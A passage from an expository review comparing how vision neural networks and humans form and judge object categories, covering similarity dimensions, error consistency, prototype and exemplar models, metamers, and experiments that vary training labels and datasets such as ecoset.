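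The idiosyncratic dimensions contributed as much to a model's overall similarities as the universal ones, which helps explain why a linear transformation is so effective. A network seems to contain some dimensions that it shares with people and other networks, and many that nobody can interpret, but its raw distances don't give the shared ones more weight. This may also explain how VGG-16 can have a visual bias when the dimensions common to many models are mostly semantic.

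Mahner and colleagues conclude that training data does not account for universality. Six networks trained on ImageNet-1k and six similar ones trained on the full ImageNet did not differ, and seven CLIP models trained on different web collections differed less than seven models picked at random. Neither comparison is strong evidence that data is unimportant, because twelve networks can reveal only a large effect and at least three of the seven web collections share Common Crawl as a source. Data mattered when the collections were more extreme. In a family of four networks that differed only in their training images, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored above 0.10. The result is better read as a threshold, where any broad collection of object photographs, including ImageNet, may be enough for the shared dimensions.

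Most of the 162 models came from a collection assembled for a 2024 study, so the results describe an earlier generation of vision networks and not the general-purpose systems of 2026.

### Better models and brain recordings

If capable models and brains both approach the same representation of reality, better models should also predict brain activity more accurately. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* derives this prediction and treats it as a test of the convergence hypothesis. To check this for vision, researchers record how neurons respond to a set of pictures, usually in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, an area important for recognising objects. They then fit a linear model that predicts the responses from a network's representation, and test it on new pictures.

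In the early years of deep learning, more accurate networks were better at predicting inferior temporal responses. Mineault and colleagues point out that this improvement has since stalled. Linsley and colleagues reported in 2023 that the trend had reversed, and that networks became worse at predicting these responses as their ImageNet accuracy rose. Muttenthaler and colleagues mention earlier findings that networks trained on more data make somewhat more human-like errors but don't necessarily fit brain recordings better.

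This is hard to reconcile with the idea that capability drives models towards a representation they share with brains, but it doesn't rule out a shared representation. In the study by Mahner and colleagues, the more universal a model's dimensions were, the better it predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques (a correlation of 0.74). But universality had almost no correlation with ImageNet accuracy (−0.04) or the number of parameters (0.08). These results suggest that vision models share some structure with one another and with primates, but don't acquire more of it by getting bigger or more accurate.

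A score may also stall because the brain recordings cover too few pictures. Brain experiments use far fewer pictures than training sets do, so they may not test the differences that a network uses to distinguish thousands of kinds of object. The odd-one-out results make this explanation less convincing, since they show a similar lack of progress with 1,854 kinds of object and millions of human answers.

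### Dataset, size and objective vary together

The studies disagree about whether larger models match human judgments better. Muttenthaler and colleagues found no relation between the number of parameters and the match with people. Demircan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48, and suggest that their learning tasks are more demanding. A simpler possible explanation is that developers train their largest models on their largest datasets. In the same study, the number of training images correlated with the match at 0.52. The main weakness of comparing finished models is that an apparent effect of size may be due to the data, or the reverse.

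Comparisons between image collections also vary several things at once. JFT-3B has about 2,500 times as many images as ImageNet-1k and 30 times as many classes, but the network trained on it was also the largest vision transformer the researchers could obtain. CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier in the number of images, their source, the filter that selected them, the use of captions and the training objective. When CLIP matches human similarity judgments better, any of these differences could be the reason.

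Researchers can reduce the problem by looking for models that differ in only one way, as both groups did, but they are limited to models that others have already trained. Even the networks trained on the same YFCC images differed in both captions and objective. Demircan and colleagues say they would ideally train every combination of architecture, size, objective and dataset, which is too expensive. Four architectures in four sizes, with five objectives and five datasets, would already require 400 training runs.

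When ViT-B/16 was trained on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k, its score after transformation rose from 50.5 to 56.5 percent. ImageNet-21k has more photographs, more kinds of object, and broad classes as well as narrow ones, and any of these differences could explain the gain. ViT-L/16, a larger network of the same design, showed no gain from the change of dataset.

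## Comparing how people and models decide category membership

To learn where people and models draw the boundaries of a category, researchers ask both to name the same pictures and compare the answers picture by picture, including the wrong ones. This also helps show which pictures of dogs, for example, people consider good examples and which ones make them hesitate. Similarity judgments do not provide this information. Someone may find a husky more like a wolf than like a chihuahua, yet call the husky and the chihuahua dogs and the wolf something else.

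### Prototypes and exemplars

Psychologists have long debated two accounts of how people decide that a new object is, say, a bird. In a prototype model, a person compares the object with an average of the birds they have seen. In an exemplar model, they compare it with every bird they remember and add up the similarities. Both accounts explain why a robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin. The two accounts differ most for categories with irregular boundaries, which an exemplar model can represent but a simple prototype model cannot. In laboratory experiments with artificial shapes, exemplar models have usually predicted people's choices better.

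Testing these models on photographs requires a list of features for each picture, which a neural network can supply. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, wrote both models in a common form that could use such features. If y is the feature list of a new image, its similarity to a category C is

prototype: S(y, C) = exp(−Σₖ (yₖ − μₖ)² / σₖ²)

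exemplar: S(y, C) = Σₓ exp(−β Σₖ wₖ (yₖ − xₖ)²)

where k runs over the features, x runs over the known members of the category, and μ is the average of those members. The values σₖ² and wₖ set how much a difference in feature k counts, and β sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Both models then predict how often people choose category i:

P(i) = S(y, Cᵢ)^γ / (S(y, C₁)^γ + S(y, C₂)^γ + …)

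With a large γ, people nearly always choose the most similar category. With a γ of zero, they choose at random.

Suppose a single feature describes each image, with the known birds at 0 and 3 and the known planes at 4 and 5. A new image at 3.2 is closer to the average plane, at 4.5, than to the average bird, at 1.5. With β, γ and all the weights set to 1, the prototype model predicts that 23 percent of people will answer "bird". The exemplar model predicts 63 percent, because one of the known birds is only 0.2 away.

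### Half a million judgments of small photographs

Battleday and colleagues collected human labels for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The images measure 32 by 32 pixels, so the researchers enlarged them. On Mechanical Turk, 2,570 people each sorted 200 images by clicking one of the ten class names, which produced 511,400 judgments, or about 51 per image. Participants matched the official label 95 percent of the time on average, and they were unanimous on about a third of the images. They most often confused cats with dogs, deer with horses, and cars with trucks.

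The researchers then combined the prototype and exemplar models with five kinds of features. The two simple kinds were raw pixels and a hand-designed description of edge directions. A third came from BiGAN, a network that learns to generate images without labels. The other two came from AlexNet and the newer DenseNet, classifiers trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled images. For each combination, the researchers fitted the weights to some of the human judgments and tested the predictions on the rest.

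The choice of features mattered much more for predicting people's answers than the choice between prototypes and exemplars. Features from the two classifiers worked well, especially DenseNet's, while pixels, edges and BiGAN did poorly. With DenseNet's features, the exemplar model and a prototype model with separate weights for each category both predicted people's answers better than DenseNet's own output probabilities did. Their advantage was clearest on images people disagreed about. The best prototype model also identified people's second most common answer about 3 percent more often than DenseNet alone and 2 percent more often than the exemplar model.

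Prototype models did unexpectedly well, given that decades of laboratory results had favoured exemplar models. In simulations, Battleday and colleagues found that exemplar models do better on complicated categories when images have only a few features and there are many examples to learn from. With many features, the two kinds of model do about equally well. The classifiers' features might also favour prototypes, since training pushes a network to separate its classes with simple boundaries. But the more flexible prototype models also matched the exemplar model on pixel and edge features, which are not trained to produce such boundaries.

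Networks can learn something like graded membership from all-or-nothing labels, which counts against one version of the dataset hypothesis. Every training label in CIFAR-10 places an image wholly in one class, yet the classifiers' features contained much of the information needed to predict where people are unsure. BiGAN's poor results suggest that labels can help, although its training also differed from the classifiers' in other ways. The classifiers' result might not hold for more specialized labels, such as ImageNet's terrier breeds, because CIFAR-10's labels are ordinary words.

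However, people in this experiment probably disagreed mostly because the tiny pictures lacked the detail to tell a cat from a dog. A person can also see a bookend clearly and still be unsure whether it is furniture, and small pictures of cats and dogs cannot test that kind of doubt.

### Typicality

An earlier study, *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images* (Lake, Zaremba and colleagues, 2015), looked for graded structure in networks trained on ImageNet. The researchers asked people how good an example of its category each photograph was, then compared these ratings with the scores that networks gave the photographs for the same category. The networks' scores predicted the ratings to a substantial degree, while simpler image features did not.

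The training labels did not mark which pictures were typical, so typicality was a by-product of learning to classify. This fits Rosch and Mervis's explanation of typicality by family resemblance, since a classifier also gives a picture a higher score for a class when it has features that are common in that class and rare in the others. Here too, ImageNet's labels did not prevent a human-like result.

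It is harder to predict how typical a kind of object is of its category than how typical a photograph is of one kind. People consider penguins atypical birds, however good the photograph. Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024) found in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* that language models matched people's typicality ratings for kinds better than vision models, and that combining the two worked better than either alone. Even well-chosen pictures therefore seem to lack some of what makes a kind typical.

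Researchers also use network scores as a substitute for human ratings. Bavaresco, Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models*, chose the best example of each ImageNet animal class by taking the image that a network classified most confidently. For fruits that are not ImageNet classes, they measured typicality by an image's average distance from other images of the same fruit. These definitions are convenient, but researchers who use them assume that networks and people agree, which is what a typicality test is supposed to measure.

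### Sixteen names for a thousand classes

To test people on ImageNet pictures in 2018, Geirhos and colleagues had to merge the dataset's classes into 16 everyday categories: five kinds of animal (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five kinds of vehicle (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, bottle, clock, knife, oven and keyboard). They used WordNet's hierarchy to do this and left out classes that fit none of the 16, which reduced the training set to about a fifth of its original size.

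The rule for merging classes into categories can change a network's answer. The 2018 study added the probabilities of all the classes in a category, whereas later studies by the same group averaged them. Suppose a network gives each of 120 dog classes a probability of 0.004 and each of two knife classes a probability of 0.2. Adding gives 0.48 for *dog* and 0.40 for *knife*, so the answer is "dog". Averaging gives 0.004 and 0.2, so the answer is "knife".

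With one type of distortion in the 2018 study, a network answered "dog" or "bird" far too often. Both categories contain many ImageNet classes, so adding the class scores may have contributed. Part of a measured difference between people and a network can therefore come from how the scoring rule combines ImageNet's classes, rather than from what the network has learned about dogs. Adding is unlikely to explain why the same network answered "bottle" for nearly every picture with strong noise.

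A test with sixteen categories is also coarse. Most of the categories differ so much that undistorted photographs produce few errors, so researchers blur the pictures, add noise or reduce them to outlines.

### Agreement on individual errors

Two systems can have the same accuracy but misclassify entirely different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, argued that systems with the same strategy should make errors on the same images. The rate of agreement alone doesn't show whether they do, because accurate systems agree mostly by being right. Two observers who are each right 95 percent of the time must agree on at least 90 percent of images, even if they never misclassify the same one.

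Error consistency corrects for this. If the two accuracies are p₁ and p₂, independent observers would both be right or both be wrong on a share of images equal to

expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ, compares the observed share with this:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means the two systems are right and wrong on exactly the same images.

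Suppose a person names 80 of 100 pictures correctly and a model names 70. If their errors were independent, the expected share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong would be 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. If both are wrong on 12 pictures, both are right on 62, so the observed share is 0.74 and κ is 0.12 / 0.38, or about 0.32. At these accuracies, κ can be at most about 0.74, when the model misses every picture the person misses plus ten more, because κ can reach 1 only if the two accuracies are equal.

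Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied the measure to 16 ImageNet networks and to human answers from an earlier experiment. In one test, each picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average κ on these pictures was 0.331 between two people, 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, and 0.080 between a person and the older AlexNet. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made errors more like people's on silhouettes, but not on these pictures or on line drawings.

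The networks made very similar errors. CORnet-S, which its developers had designed to resemble the primate visual system, had a κ of 0.711 with ResNet-50 on the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, but only 0.066 with people. On line drawings, the two networks that agreed most had quite different designs, one with 18 layers and the other with 121. All 16 networks had learned from ImageNet, so their training data was an obvious possible explanation for the similarity.

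### What determines a network's errors

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested this suspicion with two comparisons, one between networks with different designs and one between networks trained on different images. The second comparison used Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which the style of a painting replaces each photograph's original texture. The table gives the error consistency on five kinds of altered picture.

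| Networks compared | Sketches | Stylised | Edges | Silhouettes | Shape–texture conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and VGG-16, both trained on ImageNet | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

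Changing the images altered the errors more than changing the network did, although the difference was tiny for silhouettes. Both versions of ImageNet use the same classes, so the images must be responsible. The figure of 0.09 may exaggerate the effect, because a network trained on stylised pictures is probably much more accurate on them, and unequal accuracies limit how high κ can be. The comparison also measures agreement only between networks, so it shows that a dataset strongly affects a network's errors, but not that more natural photographs would make those errors more like people's.

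The 2021 study compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. The people viewed each picture in a laboratory for a fifth of a second. On five sets (the table's sketches, edges, silhouettes and conflicting pictures, plus blurred ones), more accurate models also made more human-like errors, and models trained on 14 million to 940 million images did especially well. On the other 12 sets, including stylised pictures and those with noise or low contrast, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors.

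Training on more images therefore helped in some cases, but the number of images does not fully explain the results. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, was more accurate than people overall, but its errors were not much like theirs. CLIP, trained on 400 million images with captions, made much more human-like errors. To find out why, Geirhos and colleagues used CLIP to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet images, since the original labels contain mistakes, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. It was no more robust to distortion than the original ResNet-50, so better labels are unlikely to explain CLIP's advantage. CLIP's training objective was not enough by itself either, because a ResNet-50 trained with it did badly on the altered pictures.

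The study also provides some evidence that ImageNet's thousand classes are not the cause of these errors. On sketches, self-supervised networks, which learn their representations without labels, made largely the same errors as ordinary classifiers. However, these networks could not name anything until researchers added a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels, so the labels still influenced their answers.

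### Models that outperform people

By the mid-2020s, the best models were more accurate than people on many distorted pictures. *LAION-C* (2025) introduced new distortions for testing models trained on web-scale collections, which might already contain the older kinds. The best models outperformed people on these too, and error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4. *LAION-C* interprets the models as becoming less human-like by exceeding human accuracy.

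That follows partly from arithmetic. If people name 60 percent of the pictures correctly and a model names 90 percent, κ cannot exceed 0.29, even if people also miss every picture the model misses. A low κ between people and a very accurate model is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a different strategy, unless κ between people is much higher than this limit.

Another problem with averaging over mild and severe distortions is that when a picture is so degraded that people are guessing, they no longer agree with one another, and no model can be expected to agree with them. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the human data from the 2021 study and ranked 65 distortion conditions by how much they lowered human accuracy. They then excluded the most extreme group, in which people performed at chance level.

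The ranking of models depended on how strongly the images were distorted. With mild distortions, convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 made more human-like errors than vision transformers did, but with strong distortions the order reversed. Image-text models such as CLIP did well in both ranges. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

Xu and colleagues also measured how often two observers who were both wrong gave the same wrong answer, which κ does not measure. People often did so when the distortion was mild, apparently because a slightly degraded picture tends to suggest one particular alternative. Some kinds of mild distortion misled models in the same way. Xu and colleagues could not tell whether the differences between families of models, including the good results of image-text models, came from architecture or training.

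### Recovering a category from people and from models

All of these tests start with a collection of photographs, so they can miss parts of a category that the collection leaves out. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (Sanborn and Griffiths, 2008) describes a method that avoids this problem. A participant sees an image and an altered version of it and picks the better example of, say, a dog. The chosen image is then altered to create the next pair, and the process repeats many times.

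The sequence of choices can reveal the whole category. Let p(x) be the strength of image x as an example. If people choose a new image x′ over x with probability p(x′) / (p(x) + p(x′)), moves from x to x′ occur in the long run at a rate proportional to

p(x) × p(x′) / (p(x) + p(x′))

provided that the experimenters propose alterations equally often in both directions. Exchanging x and x′ leaves this expression unchanged, so the moves in the two directions balance, and the sequence visits each image in proportion to its strength. An image three times as strong as another wins three quarters of their direct comparisons and appears three times as often. The images collected along the way are therefore a sample of what the participants accept as dogs, with the best examples appearing most often.

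Sanborn and Griffiths used simple stick figures. Later researchers produced realistic pictures by altering the inputs of an image-generating network. But the network can only produce what it has learned from its training data, so the dataset again limits which members of the category people can choose.

Researchers can look for images that a model treats as equivalent and test whether people also consider them the same kind of thing. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, while a late layer of a network may have only a few thousand, so many different images must have nearly the same representation.

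In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can recognise images that a network treats as equivalent to a photograph. They started with noise and adjusted its pixels until a chosen layer of the network responded almost exactly as it did to the photograph. They called the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different lights that look the same to people. When the layer was late in the network, the model treated the metamer as it would the photograph, but people often could not recognise it.

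People had trouble recognising metamers from both supervised and unsupervised networks, so ImageNet's labels are not the main cause. Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too, and those they did recognise tended to be the ones people recognised. If training images alone determined which differences a network ignores, networks trained on the same images should recognise one another's metamers. The mismatch between people and networks therefore seems to come largely from the networks' design and training procedure. Targeted changes to the models made their metamers easier for people to recognise, but did not remove the mismatch.

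Metamers can look nothing like a photograph, so they show what a network fails to exclude from a category more than how it sorts ordinary pictures. This may also reconcile the metamer findings with the error consistency results. Networks trained on ImageNet make similar errors on altered photographs, where their shared training data still partly constrains their responses, but that data does little to constrain their responses to images far from any photograph.

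### Different features for different categories

Prototype models with separate weights for each category did well in Battleday and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that people attend to different features when they think about birds and about trucks. Bavaresco and colleagues found something similar within VGG-19, a network trained to classify ImageNet pictures, although they tested similarity within categories rather than membership. For each set of pictures, such as animals, fruits or furniture, they searched for the subset of the network's 4,096 features that produced similarities closest to people's ratings of how alike the pictures were.

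Removing the other features improved the match. For animals, the share of variation in human ratings that the network explained (R²) rose from 0.34 to 0.60 with 869 features kept, and for furniture from 0.07 to 0.19 with 703. The study measured these gains on the same ratings it had used to choose the features, so they are probably too high. But earlier work by the group found that the method also improves predictions for new pictures.

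The chosen features differed greatly between categories. Only one feature appeared in all five single-category subsets. The animal and fruit subsets shared about 150 features, only slightly more than the 133 expected for two random subsets of those sizes (869 × 626 / 4,096). The fruit and vegetable subsets shared about 164, roughly twice as many as expected by chance.

Unreliable feature selection could also produce such low overlaps. A second experiment makes that less likely, at least for animals, where separate halves of the ratings within each type of pair, similar or dissimilar, led to largely the same features. The features chosen for similar pairs overlapped much less with those chosen for dissimilar pairs.

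These results suggest a cause other than the training data. The network already contained the information needed for a better match with people, as was also the case with the linear transformations that Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted. Part of the mismatch may come from using one fixed set of distances for every category, while people change what they pay attention to.

### Categories without words

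Macaques provide a comparison without ImageNet or language. Neuroscientists recently trained three of them to drag a picture to one of two boxes according to a hidden rule, such as animate or inanimate, natural or artificial, and mammal or other animal. The monkeys learned each rule within days from about a hundred pictures. They then applied three of these rules to large sets of new THINGS photographs with 75 to 93 percent accuracy, and did about as well on kinds of object not seen in training. In an earlier animate-or-inanimate test, their errors were concentrated on atypical examples, such as a coiled snake.

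Two other rules were much harder for the monkeys. They were right only 46 to 64 percent of the time when separating things related to fire from things related to water, and were at chance level when separating objects from Western and Eastern cultures. People were nearly perfect on both. Networks trained on ImageNet also did poorly, while CLIP performed above chance. Across all the tasks, the monkeys' answers most resembled those of networks trained only on images, and people's most resembled those of networks trained on images and text.

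The monkeys had grown up in a laboratory, so their visual experience was not representative of the world. They could still learn *animate* and *mammal*, which suggests that unrepresentative images need not prevent a system from learning broad categories. The monkeys and the ImageNet networks seem to have lacked knowledge that pictures do not easily convey, such as what a fire extinguisher is for. CLIP could have acquired some of this knowledge from captions or from its much larger set of pictures.

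## Training experiments that change the labels or the images

CLIP, the ImageNet networks and the monkeys all learned from different pictures in different ways, so comparing their answers cannot show which difference mattered. Researchers who train their own networks can change one thing at a time, either by giving the same photographs new labels or by keeping the labels and altering the photographs. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether a dataset causes a model's concepts to differ from people's, but what each one shows depends on what the researchers kept the same.

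### From two classes to a thousand

In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained hundreds of networks on ImageNet photographs and varied only the number of label classes, from 2 to 64, with ImageNet's own thousand classes for comparison.

They created the broad classes automatically. A finished network, such as CLIP, first computed a representation of each of 1.26 million photographs. Principal component analysis then found the direction in which these representations varied most (the first component), the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Each photograph has a score on each component, and the median score divides the collection in half. One such split gives two classes, two splits give four, and n splits give 2ⁿ. For eight classes, the label is

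label = 4b₁ + 2b₂ + b₃

where each b is 1 if the photograph scores above the median on that component and 0 otherwise. A photograph above the median on the first and third components but not on the second belongs to class 5. In CLIP's representation, the first component separates natural objects from manufactured ones, and the second runs from big cats to fruit on branches. The eight classes made from CLIP held between 94,000 and 221,000 photographs each.

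The new networks started from random weights, and only their labels came from CLIP. Most had a design similar to AlexNet's. Mehta and Bonner used the same photographs, training schedule and mild augmentation (random changes to the training images) for every number of classes, so only the labels and the size of the final layer differed. They trained three networks per condition, each from different starting weights.

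To compare the networks with people, they used representational similarity analysis on the THINGS concepts, averaging each network's representations over all the photographs of a concept. They picked each network's best layer on 370 concepts and scored that layer on the other 1,484, so the choice of layer could not inflate the result.

Networks trained on eight broad classes matched human similarities substantially better than networks trained on a thousand. With labels from CLIP, training on just two classes was enough to beat every thousand-class network. The eight-class network also scored higher than all ten ready-made models, including two versions of CLIP and the large self-supervised model DINOv3. This result is weaker than the advantage over the thousand-class networks because Mehta and Bonner did not test the differences from the ready-made models statistically, and those models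 also had different training data and methods.

The eight-class network matched human judgments better for 82 percent of the concepts and, on average, in all ten broader groups that Mehta and Bonner examined. The improvement was largest for living things and smallest for body parts and clothing. Three newer designs (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer) showed the same pattern, although the researchers trained only one network per condition for these.

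ImageNet-1k's many dog breeds cannot fully explain the poor match, because Mehta and Bonner used the class list of the 2010 competition, which predates the 90 breeds that the organisers added in 2012. Having a thousand classes seems to be enough to produce a poor match, even without so many dog breeds.

In another experiment, Mehta and Bonner kept only ten photographs per ImageNet class, about 1 percent of the training set. Networks trained with broad labels on these 10,000 photographs matched human similarities better than a thousand-class network trained on about a million.

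Comparisons with brain data gave a similar but weaker result. The researchers compared the networks with brain scans of eight people looking at natural scenes and with electrode recordings from two macaques. In the higher visual areas of both species, networks trained on as few as eight classes matched the brain data at least as well as networks trained on a thousand.

### Knowledge hidden in the labels

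An eight-class label consists of only three yes-or-no answers, but deciding those answers may take a lot of knowledge. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, and its components reflect what it learned. The network trained on 10,000 photographs therefore benefited indirectly from a far larger collection. The experiment does not show that a visual system can learn human-like similarities from so few images.

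Labels from models other than CLIP also gave a better match with people than ImageNet's thousand classes did. Labels derived from AlexNet did so even though it had learned only from ImageNet and those classes. Labels from DINOv3, which learned without captions or class names, did so when there were at least eight classes. The useful divisions were evidently already present in representations that people would not consider especially human-like.

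Mehta and Bonner also made eight classes without using a network's representations, by combining three distinctions that neuroscientists consider important in the visual cortex: natural or manufactured, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A language model assigned each ImageNet class to one of the eight combinations, and the researchers corrected the assignments by hand. Networks trained on these classes matched the thousand-class networks on human brain data and beat them on similarity judgments, but did slightly worse than those trained on CLIP's classes. Networks trained on broad WordNet categories also beat the thousand-class networks on similarity judgments, if there were at least ten categories.

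A broad label helps only if it follows a meaningful division of the pictures. As a control, the researchers applied the same median splits to the raw pixels of shrunken photographs, producing classes based on features such as brightness and contrast. Networks trained on these classes matched the higher visual areas worse than an untrained network did.

These controls make it unlikely that CLIP's knowledge alone produced the result. But the labels had already separated animals from artefacts or made some similar distinction, so the controls do not show that a network discovers human categories on its own. Mehta and Bonner do not settle where a brain would get such a signal, but suggest that it might be partly innate or come from feedback between brain areas.

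### Scores that reward broad groups

The other doubt is that a model could score well on the test by separating food from vehicles, even if it could not identify which two fruits are most alike. If 1,484 concepts fell into ten equal groups, about 90 percent of the pairs would combine concepts from different groups.

Suppose people rank the 15 possible pairs of three animals and three vehicles from most to least similar, and place all six within-group pairs above all nine cross-group pairs. A model that distinguishes only animals from vehicles, giving every within-group pair one similarity and every cross-group pair a lower one, would still have a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking.

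The result for 82 percent of concepts does not remove this doubt, because Mehta and Bonner scored each concept by its similarities to all the others, most of which belong to different groups. Comparing only the pairs within each group would have been a better check. People do use the broad divisions when they judge similarity, so a network that reproduces them has become more like people in that respect, but its concept of *dog* or *chair* may be no more human-like within those divisions. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that people recognise many more categories than can be learned from a handful of broad distinctions.

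The thousand-class networks may also have been at a disadvantage. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that an ImageNet classifier's class scores matched human judgments better than the layer before them did, but Mehta and Bonner excluded those scores. They also trained every network with label smoothing, which had lowered agreement with people in the earlier comparison. It is unclear how much either choice contributed.

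The eight-class network beat CLIP on raw distances, but it may not contain more of what people know about objects. In the earlier comparison, a linear transformation greatly improved CLIP's match with people, and Mehta and Bonner did not use one in their test on human judgments. When they allowed linear reweighting in a test on human brain data, the advantage of broad labels disappeared. Networks trained on eight classes came close to the thousand-class networks, and those trained on 32 matched them. Broad labels therefore seem to change mainly how strongly a network's distances reflect human distinctions, and to a lesser extent whether the network represents those distinctions at all. Still, the broad-label networks were not just simplified versions of the thousand-class ones, since reducing a thousand-class representation to its leading components did not reproduce their match with people.

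### Everyday names and broader names

Ahn and colleagues had changed label granularity on a smaller scale in 2021. Besides the networks they trained on either 30 everyday names (such as *lion*) or ten broader ones (such as *mammal*), they trained others on both kinds of name in succession, always with the same design and photographs. They then tested all the networks on 9,697 odd-one-out answers from 51 people, dividing the triplets by how the three objects were related:

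| Objects in the triplet | Number of triplets | Trained on broad names | Trained on everyday names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two from one broad category (lemon, orange, minivan) | 435 | about 90% | 87% |
| All from different broad categories (lemon, orangutan, minivan) | 1,375 | 63% | 59% |
| All from one broad category (lemon, orange, banana) | 10 | 59% | 56% |

On the triplets in the last row, the network trained on broad names did slightly better than the one trained on the other kind of name, and networks trained on both kinds reached 62 percent. If the doubt about broad groups were right, and broad names taught a network nothing about the differences within a category, the first network should have done worse. However, the gaps between the networks' scores were not statistically significant, and ten triplets are too few to settle the question.

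Training on broad names alone gave the weakest match to brain scans of three people. The similarities between categories correlated with those in the scans at 0.42 for broad names, 0.50 for everyday names and 0.54 for broad names followed by everyday ones. Only the difference between 0.42 and 0.54 was reliable. This is less favourable to broad labels than Mehta and Bonner's result, although their WordNet classes also had to be fairly numerous (57) to beat the thousand classes on human brain data.

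Ahn and colleagues then mixed up the broad categories, so that a flute, a lemon and a lion might share a label, and trained a network on these labels before teaching it the 30 everyday names. It sometimes did as well as the network that had learned the real broad categories first, both in recognising distorted pictures and in matching brain activity. Meaningless classes were harmful in Mehta and Bonner's pixel control, but those networks never learned anything else, while Ahn and colleagues' network went on to learn real names. The extra round of training may also have helped regardless of the labels.

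None of these networks learned dog breeds, so the study does not compare ImageNet's narrow classes with everyday ones. Ahn and colleagues cite an experiment by Peterson and colleagues (2018) that made this comparison. Networks trained on basic-level names, either from the start or after training on narrower names, predicted human similarity judgments better than networks trained only on the narrower names. Because the photographs did not change, this result and Mehta and Bonner's both suggest that part of the mismatch between people and ImageNet classifiers comes from the labels.

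### Choosing classes from everyday speech

The experiments so far reused photographs that other researchers had collected for ImageNet's classes. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2021), in *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models of human vision*, instead built a new training set, ecoset, from the things people talk about. They scored English nouns by how often they occurred in American film and television subtitles and by how concrete people had rated them:

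index = ½ × (frequency / highest frequency) + ½ × (concreteness / highest concreteness)

A noun a quarter as frequent as the most common one, with a concreteness rating of 4.8 when the highest is 5, would score 0.125 + 0.48, or about 0.61. Mehrer and colleagues reviewed the 3,500 highest-scoring nouns by hand. They removed parts of objects and names that were too broad (*animal*) or too narrow (*terrier*), keeping names like *dog*, and merged synonyms. They kept 565 basic-level categories with at least 700 photographs each, more than 1.5 million in total. Unlike ImageNet-1k, the list includes *man*, *woman* and *child*.

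For each of two network designs, the researchers trained ten networks on ecoset and ten on ImageNet-1k. The designs were AlexNet and vNet, a ten-layer network whose units respond to larger parts of the picture in each successive layer, as neurons do in successive human visual areas. The researchers compared the networks' raw similarities with brain scans of five people who had seen 1,200 scenes and fifteen people who had seen 92 separate objects.

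Training on ecoset improved the match between the networks' later layers and higher visual areas for both designs and both sets of scans. On the scenes, AlexNet explained up to 13 percentage points more of the variation that people have in common, and vNet explained up to 17 more. On the objects, the gains were up to 12 points for AlexNet and 9 for vNet. Ecoset networks also matched human similarity judgments of the 92 objects better, by about 6 or 7 points in the final layer. Mehrer and colleagues call the gains modest, but they are unlikely to be due to chance because they were consistent across designs and datasets.

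ImageNet-1k has more classes than ecoset and a different distribution of photographs per class. To check whether these differences mattered, the researchers reduced both datasets to 565 classes with the same distribution and retrained vNet, and ecoset's advantage remained.

Even with this control, ecoset has different classes from ImageNet-1k and therefore different photographs, so the experiment can't show which difference is responsible. Only 12.7 percent of ecoset's photographs also appear in ImageNet-1k, but about 94 percent came from the full ImageNet, whose creators used the same kind of web search and annotator check as for ImageNet-1k. The two collections therefore share most of the biases of that method. This makes the choice of classes the more likely cause, although a photograph chosen to illustrate *dog* can still differ from one chosen to illustrate *whippet*.

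Ecoset helped most with people and animals, even though only 19 percent of its categories are animate, compared with 39 percent of ImageNet-1k's. Mehrer and colleagues suggest that this may be because ecoset's categories are better chosen and avoid very narrow distinctions. Mehta and Bonner's broad labels also helped most with living things. Both results fit the idea that classifiers trained on ImageNet exaggerate the differences between similar animals, because training rewards the models for telling them apart.

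The pattern may explain why Muttenthaler and colleagues found that ecoset networks did worse than ImageNet ones on the THINGS triplets. Of the 92 objects in the earlier test, 48 were faces or bodies of people and animals, while only about 11 percent of THINGS concepts are animate. A benefit concentrated in animate objects would therefore affect the THINGS results much less. Muttenthaler and colleagues also applied a linear transformation first, which would have removed any advantage that came only from better weighting. A collection designed around human categories can thus look better or worse than ImageNet, depending on the test objects and the method of comparison.

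Ecoset's categories are also those of a particular culture. Mehrer and colleagues acknowledge that American subtitles bias the list towards Western life.

### The elephant-skinned cat

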